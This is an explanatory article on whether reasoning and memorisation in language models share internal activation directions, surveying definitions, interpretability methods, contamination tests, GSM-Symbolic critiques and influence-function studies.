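# Whether reasoning and memorisation in language models share internal directions, and what that implies for generalisation

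## What it would mean for reasoning and memorisation to share a direction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that these probabilities fit an enormous body of text. Because that text includes many questions with their answers, a trained model that answers a question correctly may have worked the answer out, or it may have retrieved something that training stored in the weights. Researchers usually call the first reasoning and the second memorisation. Some ask whether reasoning and memorisation correspond to directions in the space of the network's internal states, and whether they share one.

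A model that calculates will answer 95 to "What is 36 + 59?" and 96 to "What is 37 + 59?" A model that has only stored the line "36 + 59 = 95" will also get the first question right, but it will have to guess at the second unless training stored that sum too. Both models will score the same on a test of familiar sums. They differ in generalisation, meaning success on inputs that training did not contain, and most practical uses of a model depend on that.

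A model can use both recall and calculation to answer the same question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the result (something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92), while the other finds the last digit (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5). Together they yield 95. The last-digit pathway uses an addition table for single digits that the model memorised in training, so recall is part of the calculation. This lookup is also quite general. The same component was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, and when the researchers swapped it for the component that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year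 changed from 1995 to 1998. These traces come from a simplified substitute for the model, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The traces therefore establish that such a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

### Senses of memorisation

The word "memorisation" has at least six uses in this literature, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

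Verbatim recitation means reproducing a training passage word for word. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tests for it by giving a model the first part of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. The paper distinguishes this from factual recall, which means answering a question from a fact stored in the weights, however the question is phrased. For example, a model that has read an article on cats' eyes should be able to explain why cats see well in the dark, even if the article never posed the question. The paper trains Llama and Gemma models on documents about invented events, so that they can learn the facts only from that training. Factual recall in this sense is already a kind of generalisation, because the model can use the fact without repeating the original wording. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) does not equate factual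 recall with memorisation, because a model may answer a factual question by retrieval, from general knowledge or by reasoning.

Label memorisation means learning a particular, often wrong, answer to a particular training question. Suppose someone trains a model on "36 + 59 = 12" until it answers 12. No correct calculation gives 12, so the answer must depend on what training stored about this one item. Wrong labels are useful to experimenters because a correct answer could come from either calculation or memorisation.

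A model can also retrieve test answers because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on LiveMathBench, a newly released set. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. However, a model that has seen a solution may still be able to calculate it, so these results do not establish how Qwen answers any given problem when it receives the full text.

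Failure on altered problems is a behavioural sense of the word. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must determine who does which. They then altered each puzzle slightly, keeping the principle and the difficulty, and defined a memorisation score:

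score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after they are altered. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the alteration, the ratio is two thirds and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.3. A model can score low because it still solves the altered puzzles or because it solved few puzzles to begin with. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish solving by memorising, solving by reasoning and not solving, and they interpret a low score as reasoning only when accuracy is high. A high score could also come from a half-learned method that works on some puzzles but fails on their altered versions.

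Counterfactual memorisation, finally, asks what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea from an earlier definition of label memorisation in classifiers. For a training text x,

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

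Retraining a model for every text would take too much compute, so for each dataset they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. They estimated mem(x) for a document as the difference in next-token accuracy between the models trained on it and the models that weren't. A notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while reports on stock options, which followed a template and had many near-copies in the data, scored under 0.04.

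Text that occurs often scores low on the counterfactual measure, because removing one copy changes little if a hundred others remain. Yet Kirchenbauer and colleagues note from earlier work that repetition is also what most reliably enables a model to recite a passage. The same passage can therefore be thoroughly memorised in the verbatim sense and hardly memorised in the counterfactual sense. The line "36 + 59 = 95" would be an example, since it presumably appears on a great many web pages.

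Reasoning here means producing an answer through intermediate results that depend on the particulars of the question, by a procedure that would still give the right answer if those particulars changed. The intermediate results may appear in the text that the model writes, or only in its internal states. Reasoning in this sense can include recall. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that components representing Texas were active between question and answer, and when they replaced these with components for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate result and did not rely only on a stored copy of the whole sentence, though each of the two steps draws on a stored fact. They also found a shortcut operating beside the two-step route,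 so one answer can come from both reasoning and memorisation.

### Activations, weights and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers, which for a small model may have hundreds of entries and for a large one tens of thousands. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds to it:

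h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information between positions, for instance from "36" to the place where the answer will begin. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes the information at each position separately. Both blocks read from the residual stream through a linear map and write back by addition, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all earlier outputs. Later layers can therefore read what an earlier layer wrote, unless something removes it.

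A network's activations are the values it computes for a given input. An activation direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and an input's projection is a single number giving its position along that direction. Researchers look for directions and seldom interpret single coordinates of the residual stream, because those coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

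A weight direction, unlike an activation direction, is a component of a weight matrix that a researcher can keep or remove. The inputs 36 + 59 and 37 + 59 produce different activations but use the same weights. Adding a vector to the activations therefore changes one run of the model, while removing a component from the weights changes the model for every input. A claim that reasoning and memorisation "share a direction" could refer to either kind of direction, and evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for the other.

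A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The two pathways that add 36 and 59 form a candidate circuit, which may contain several activation directions and use many weight components.

### What the main methods can show

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference in means, which is the average activation on one class of inputs minus the average on another. Another way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. If a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information that separates the classes, but that information may not be the property of interest. When Nabi first compared mathematics problems with factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, prompt length alone separated them with about 96.5% accuracy, so a probe could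 have reached that figure by detecting length. A successful probe also does not show that later layers use the information it detects.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs. If this changes the answers as predicted, and adding a random direction of equal size does not, then activity along the chosen direction can influence the behaviour. That activity may still have little influence when the model runs without steering, particularly if only a very large multiple changes the answers.

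Ablation removes a direction or component to see what the model can no longer do. If the model loses a specific ability, that suggests it was relying on what was removed. A general drop in performance is weaker evidence, because damage to almost any heavily used part of a network will lower its scores. A result with no drop is also ambiguous, because the model may have produced the same answer in another way.

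Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. A researcher might run the model on 39 + 59, save the activations at one layer and position, and insert them at the same place while the model processes 36 + 59. If the answer changes from 95 to 98, the saved activations carry the difference between the sums. Repeating this over many layers and positions shows where the relevant information passes through the network, which is usually the first step in identifying a circuit.

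### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that the residual stream had only two coordinates. Reasoning questions average (3, 1) and recall questions average (−1, 1). The difference in means is

r = (3, 1) − (−1, 1) = (4, 0)

so the two kinds of question differ along the first coordinate, and the midpoint between them is 1. Now take an input at (2, 2). Its first coordinate is above 1, which puts it on the reasoning side. Steering it by half of r gives (2, 2) + ½ (4, 0) = (4, 2), further out than the average reasoning question.

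Ablation requires a choice. One common formula subtracts the whole projection, so that the coordinate becomes zero. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that proposed one direction for the two abilities, define ablation in this way. With the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0), the input's projection is 2, and

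(2, 2) − 2 (1, 0) = (0, 2)

But zero is below the midpoint, so the operation puts the input on the recall side. For this input, it is identical to steering by minus half of r. Setting the coordinate to the midpoint instead gives (1, 2), which is on neither side.

If a model does worse at arithmetic after the zero version, it may have lost information it needed, or the edit may have pushed it towards recall. Only the midpoint version separates these explanations, and it does so imperfectly, because few natural inputs may lie at the midpoint and later layers may handle such a state badly. Where zero falls relative to the two groups depends on the model and the layer. Nabi avoids this problem when reading positions by first subtracting the average activation of the training examples. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, that places zero at the midpoint, and the input at (2, 2) receives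 the score 2 − 1 = 1.

### Three possible answers

Hong and colleagues propose that reasoning and memorisation lie at opposite ends of one axis. Every input would then have a position between the two ends, and pushing the model towards reasoning would push it away from memorisation. If they are right, anything that strengthens one ability along the axis should weaken the other.

Reasoning and memorisation might instead depend on independent directions or on separate parts of the network. Describing an input would then take two numbers, one for each ability, and both could be high. The prompt about Dallas may be an example, since it has both a two-step route and a shortcut. If the two abilities are separate in this way, a researcher should be able to remove one and leave the other more or less intact.

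Or the network might produce memorised answers from the same intermediate results it uses for reasoned ones. The model that has learned to answer 12 to 36 + 59 may still work out that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5. A later layer may then use those results to identify the problem and replace 95 with 12. If so, disabling the addition pathways would remove both the memorised answer and the ability to add.

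All three accounts could be true of one model. In the example, the first coordinate could separate sums from questions about capital cities, while the second could rise whenever the model is partway through a passage it can recite, whatever the topic. The sum with the planted answer 12 could sit near (3, 1), among the other sums, because the network still begins by adding. The single-axis account would then describe the difference between factual recall and arithmetic, the independence account would describe verbatim recitation, and the account with shared intermediate results would describe label memorisation. Two of these accounts can contradict each other only if they concern the same sense of memorisation in the same model.

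### Three questions to ask of the evidence

Asking whether reasoning and memorisation share a direction raises three questions: whether an observer can tell them apart from the activations, whether what the observer reads causes the behaviour, and whether the underlying computation is shared. Probes and differences in means bear on the first question, and steering, ablation and patching bear on the second. The third needs something closer to a circuit, with evidence that the same components compute the same intermediate results in both cases. Nabi similarly separates "decodability" from "mechanistic stability", which means that the same causal computation implements a distinction before and after further training. Nabi accepts that a study of geometry alone cannot establish mechanistic stability.

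A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A direction that tracks prompt length may separate sums from trivia perfectly without affecting the answers. A direction that does affect the answers may only switch between two circuits with nothing in common, in which case reasoning and memorisation share a direction but no computation. They can also share computation without a direction that separates them. If the model with the planted answer adds first and substitutes 12 only near the end, its activations on that sum may be indistinguishable from those on any other sum through most of the network, because the computation is the same.

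The implications for generalisation depend on what reasoning and memorisation share. If they share a direction that switches the model between them, pushing the model towards reasoning could help it solve 37 + 59 when it has memorised only 36 + 59, provided it also has a working addition circuit. If the direction only marks what kind of question the model has received, there is no reason to expect the same push to help. If a memorised answer depends on the addition circuit, damaging that circuit to suppress memorisation would also damage the model's general ability to add.

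## Evidence from behaviour and from training data

Researchers can look for memorisation without examining a model's internals, either by altering familiar problems, as Xie and colleagues did with their puzzles, or by searching the training data for documents that made an answer likely. Claims about internal directions depend on this kind of evidence, because researchers measure the effect of steering with a test of reasoning, and a poor test limits what the experiment can show.

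### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In base 11, 36 + 59 is 94. The 6 and the 9 make fifteen, which is one eleven and four, so the last digit is 4 and the carried one makes the first digit 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The procedure is the same as in decimal except that carrying happens at eleven instead of ten, so a model with a general method for addition should get the right answer, while a model that has only stored decimal sums would tend to answer 95.

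In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven "counterfactual" tasks on this idea. They are a different group from the one that tested Qwen on MATH-500. The tasks included addition in bases other than 10, Python with list items counted from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and deductions from premises that contradict common sense. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

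A model might fail such a task because it has ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions that depend on the rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 11. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones. On most tasks the models stayed above chance, but in arithmetic some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer in text. When the researchers lengthened the sums from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which they attributed to memorisation.

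However, stored sums can hardly be the whole explanation, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for training text to have covered them all. A method that works only in base ten is a better candidate. The addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku use such a method, since they rely on a memorised table of last digits that is wrong in base 11. A model with this kind of table calculates its answers and generalises to new decimal sums, but it would fail the counterfactual test. The test detects dependence on familiar conditions, which is memorisation in a looser sense than storing answers.

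Difficulty also complicates the comparison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 may simply be harder than base 10 because it has one more digit. They also found that models and task variants with higher ordinary scores generally had higher counterfactual scores, which suggests that some ability carries over. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

### School problems with new numbers

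GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers can vary, subject to conditions such as a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each question and arranged the 5,000 problems into 50 tests, each with one version of every question. They gave the tests to 25 models, with eight worked examples and a request for a step-by-step solution in every prompt.

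GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its maths problems with one or two extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which one clause looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

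The scores below, in per cent, are from Mirzadeh and colleagues.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning. They also suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on new versions. Only the change from the first column to the second bears directly on contamination, because a model that had stored the answers to GSM8K would lose its advantage there. For GPT-4o that change is a tenth of a point. The large losses occur when clauses are added to a problem, and a model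 can fail a longer problem without having memorised the shorter one.

### Other reasons for a lower score

Chance is one of them, because with only 100 original questions, a six-point drop amounts to six questions. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the original analysis had not treated the old and new questions as two samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version that differs only in its names, so any variation among versions is evidence of fragile reasoning. They conceded that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions.

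Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a significant drop. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question containing 44 and 58 scores about 3.4 and one containing 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. When they accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant in half of those eight models.

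Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were an unlikely cause of the fall in accuracy. They checked the equations that Google's Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a problem takes four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates would give accuracies of about 95.7% and 93.4%, a gap of 2.3 points. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell by about 8 points, from 87.0% to 79.1%, so arithmetic could account for part of the fall, though probably not most of it.

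The form of the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues varied the worked examples given to the eight affected models, either by rewording the solutions or by having the models write a Python function that computes the answer. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant drop with any of the four alternative prompts. If those five had stored the answers to the original questions, we would expect them to keep at least some advantage on those questions after the examples were reworded. But a non-significant difference may still be real, and the result provides little evidence about the other three models.

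Another problem is that some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rebuilt this part of the test because the original questions were never public. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable solver might take them into account. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". On the unfiltered questions, the post found nearly the same drop as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

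Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models cannot fully explain the different result. The filter kept only 12% of the questions and may have made the test easier, since a clause that is obviously irrelevant is also less likely to mislead a model. A second AI judge kept 36% and often disagreed with the first about individual clauses, but the accuracy losses on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis to get 185 has misjudged what the question asks, rather than retrieved the answer from a stored copy of the problem. It may make this mistake because the school problems in its training data seldom contained a number that the solution did not use. That would be a harmful learned habit, but very different from label memorisation or verbatim recitation.

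A model that keeps its score on new versions of the problems is at least not relying on stored answers to the originals. But accuracy alone cannot show whether it has a general procedure or a narrower one that happens to cover the template. The same uncertainty applies to steering experiments that measure their effects on GSM-Symbolic.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model retrieves an answer, some training document presumably contained it, and removing that document should make the answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues retrained small models without such documents, but this is impractical for a large model. Influence functions instead use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document.

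The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a text records, for every weight, how much the text's log-probability would change if that weight increased slightly. A researcher computes one gradient for the model's answer and another for a training document. If the two point the same way, training on the document also made the answer more likely. The comparison includes a correction for curvature, which is how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in a given direction:

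influence(x) = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

In this formula, g is a gradient and H is the curvature, a matrix of second derivatives. For example, a model might have two weights and an answer whose gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0) and document B has the gradient (0, 1), so their gradients are equal in size but act on different weights. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, A's influence is 0.1 and B's is 1. A has less influence because the rest of the training data constrains the first weight more, so A can change it less.

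Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, which asked for two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on each answer, including its written steps, and divided the scores by the answer's information content to compare answers of different lengths.

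The answer appeared among a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the researchers counted an answer as present when its steps were in separate documents. Absence from the training data does not explain the difference, because a search of part of the sample found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The model had seen those steps, but they had little influence.

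Influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics that computes a slope. A document that helped with one reasoning question also tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no calculation. Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the overlap among reasoning questions to the formatting of the steps.

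The study supports the contrast between reasoning and factual recall well for simple mathematics. Its serious gap is that the 5 million documents, which hold 2.5 billion tokens, are a small sample of the training data. If the models answered reasoning questions from very rare documents, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have done this, because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant and because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are not rare. Contrary to their expectations, a few top documents in the larger model held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it.

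The estimates are also approximate, because they cover only the weights in the MLP blocks, treat attention as fixed and ignore later fine-tuning. As a check, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell more than it did after random removals.

These results concern where an ability came from, which doesn't determine how the model processes it. A model could learn capital cities from Wikipedia and slopes from programming sites and still process both kinds of question with the same components, or learn both from one textbook and process them separately. The influence scores make it less plausible that Command R retrieves its slope answers one by one, but they don't show whether its activations place recall and reasoning on one axis.

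### Written reasoning as an aid to recall

Many current models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also helps with plain factual recall, so such a passage does not by itself show that the model worked the answer out. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can switch reasoning on or off, on 2,000 factual questions from two datasets. Most of the questions needed only a single fact.

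The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, often by more when k was large, so the models reached answers they had hardly ever produced without reasoning. Reasoning did not appear to help more on the minority of questions that needed several steps than on the simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison.

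Part of the gain came from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The share of correct single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. Every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later positions can use what those passes computed. But on the first dataset the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning across the range of k.

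The rest of the improvement came from the content of the reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly without reasoning and correctly after listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such related facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with its reasoning switched off. The model then named the right king, but it gave another wrong answer when given filler of similar length. Across both datasets, real facts helped considerably more than filler. The first nine kings do not imply the tenth, so although the list looks like a chain of reasoning, it probably works as a cue, much as the opening of a poem brings back the next line.

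The cues can also mislead. On the first dataset, 41.4% of the passages whose facts were all correct ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing an invented fact. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions inflate these gaps because they produce both invented facts and wrong answers, but passages with invented facts still ended in a correct answer less often when the researchers compared passages for the same question. The researchers did not insert false facts themselves, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with filler and extracted facts.

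If a researcher collects activations while a model writes out its reasoning and labels them all "reasoning", many of them will reflect factual recall. A direction computed from those activations might then separate long answers from short ones, or difficult recall from easy recall, rather than reasoning from memorisation.

### Problems without a known answer

Contamination is not a concern if nobody knew the answer when the model was trained. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the official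 run, each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample and proved another. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, but Epoch AI does not count these towards its score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026, so later models may have some of the solutions in their training data.

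Astra's two solutions are hard to explain as retrieval of stored answers, because no proof was known and the model had no internet access. But it did have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and could draw on any theorem or technique it had learned, so recall may have contributed a great deal to the proofs. The 66 failures are not evidence of memorisation, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The two solutions show that a current model can produce correct mathematics that nobody had published, but they don't show which directions or circuits it used.

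## Evidence from reading activations

Hong and colleagues hypothesised that a direction in the residual stream controls whether a model reasons or relies on memory. If a model handles sums differently from questions about capital cities, its activations may differ before it writes any of the answer, so they looked for this difference at the end of the question. Reading activations can test whether a direction separates the two kinds of question and help establish what that direction detects, but it cannot test whether the direction controls how the model answers.

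### Extracting the direction

Hong and colleagues give a model each question and save the residual stream at the last token, at every layer. From that position the model will produce the first token of its answer, so it has read the whole question but written nothing. If h(x) is the vector for question x at some layer, the direction for that layer is the difference in means:

r = average h(x) over reasoning questions − average h(x) over memory questions

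They then scale r to length 1, which gives r̂, and project each question onto it:

projection of x = r̂ · h(x)

Questions with a high projection are closer to the reasoning end. The calculation gives a separate vector for each layer, so the "single direction" in the paper's title is one direction per layer. The main plots use a layer near the middle of each model.

The questions came from five existing datasets.

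| Dataset | Content | Side |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | English grade-school word problems | Reasoning |
| MGSM | Problems of the same kind in ten other languages | Reasoning |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about named people and things | Memory |
| C-Eval, humanities part | Chinese multiple-choice exam questions | Memory |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | Split between the two |

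Hong and colleagues split MMLU-Pro by having GPT-4o score each question from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). They classed questions scoring above 0.5 as reasoning and the rest as memory. They studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B, each in a base version, with only its initial training on text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

Hong and colleagues define memorisation behaviourally, as poor generalisation to altered problems, but they label questions by type, regardless of how the model answers them. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model has stored its answer, and a PopQA question counts as memory even if the model infers the answer from other facts. The direction therefore contrasts kinds of question, in practice mostly mathematics with factual recall.

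### What the projections showed

Hong and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to see whether activations for reasoning and memory questions separate. In plots of the first two components, a straight line divided the two kinds of question in all four base models. Datasets on the same side of the line tended to overlap, whatever their subject or language. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the difference between reasoning and memory questions must be among the largest in these activations.

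In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive projections and memory questions mostly had negative ones, especially in the middle layers. Zero therefore tended to fall between the two groups, which makes ablation to zero easier to interpret.

The base and instruct versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral had very similar profiles across the layers, which shows that both versions separate the questions at about the same depth. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models developed the direction during their initial training, but the vectors themselves may differ between versions. In Qwen3-0.6B, Nabi found that the direction rotated considerably during reinforcement learning, while the questions remained separable.

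Hong and colleagues also tested whether the projection varies by degree. On MMLU-Pro, they compared it with the GPT-4o score using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.840 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for Mistral-7B. They conclude that reasoning and memorisation lie on a spectrum, with questions that need both in the middle.

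Both reported correlations are weaker evidence for a spectrum than they look, because two clusters could also produce them. Suppose half the questions score above 0.5, and the direction separates the two halves perfectly but orders questions at random within each half. Spearman's correlation would still be 0.75 if no two scores were equal, and could reach about 0.87 if many were tied. The plotted projections appear to rise gradually with the score, which favours a spectrum, but correlations within each half would be a better test.

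Two sets of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues count this as support because programming draws on both recall and reasoning. But a prompt can also land near the boundary because it resembles neither group. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the groups averaged (3, 1) and (−1, 1), a programming task at (1, 9) would be halfway between them on the first coordinate but far from both.

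### The scoring prompt

The GPT-4o score depends partly on whether a question contains numbers. Hong and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 if it requires unit conversions. They also told it to subtract 0.4 if the answer appears verbatim in science textbooks, and to keep the total between 0 and 1.

Under these rules, "What is 36 + 59?" scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and counts as reasoning, even for a model that has memorised that exact line. A knights-and-knaves puzzle usually contains no numbers and requires no calculation, so it scores 0, although solving it takes several deductions. GPT-4o might have given such a puzzle a higher score than the rules allow, because the prompt also defines 1 as strictly requiring multi-step reasoning, including deductions. But the prompt's definition of 0 covers "the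 inference of humanities knowledge" as well as factual recall, and one of its worked examples gives only 0.35 to a legal question that, according to the prompt, requires multi-step reasoning.

A direction that detected only numbers would therefore separate much of MMLU-Pro in the expected way and correlate with the score. It would also do well on the other datasets, since grade-school word problems are full of numbers and questions about famous people usually aren't. Hong and colleagues discuss, for another purpose, two questions that fit this explanation. GPT-4o rated both as memory questions, but LLaMA3-8B's activations for them fell on the reasoning side. One is about the speed of a "4-G network" and the other about the speed of a sound wave with frequency 4f, so both contain a 4. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and the second also reads like the beginning of a physics calculation.

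A useful control would reverse the usual association between reasoning and numbers by comparing recall questions that have numerical answers, such as "How many symphonies did Beethoven complete?", with logic puzzles that contain no numbers. If the direction still separated recall from reasoning, numbers could not be the whole explanation.

### Prompt length and vocabulary

Nabi tested two other simple explanations, length and vocabulary, in Qwen3-0.6B. The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question, with ties counting as half. Suppose three reasoning questions have projections of 5, 3 and 1, and three recall questions have projections of 2, 0 and −1. Of the nine possible pairs, only the pair of 1 and 2 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC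 is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff chosen to separate the two classes.

Nabi first compared MATH-500 with PopQA, whose questions are much shorter, and found that prompt length alone distinguished the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added GSM8K and a second set of factual questions, TriviaQA, removed duplicates, and matched the two groups by prompt length in ten-token bands. This produced 200 questions of each kind. Every classifier in the results below was tested on questions held out from its training.

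| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.48 |
| Prompt length | 64.75% | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies | 96.00% | 0.991 |
| Difference in means, layer 18 | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates, layer 12 | 99.75% | 1.000 |

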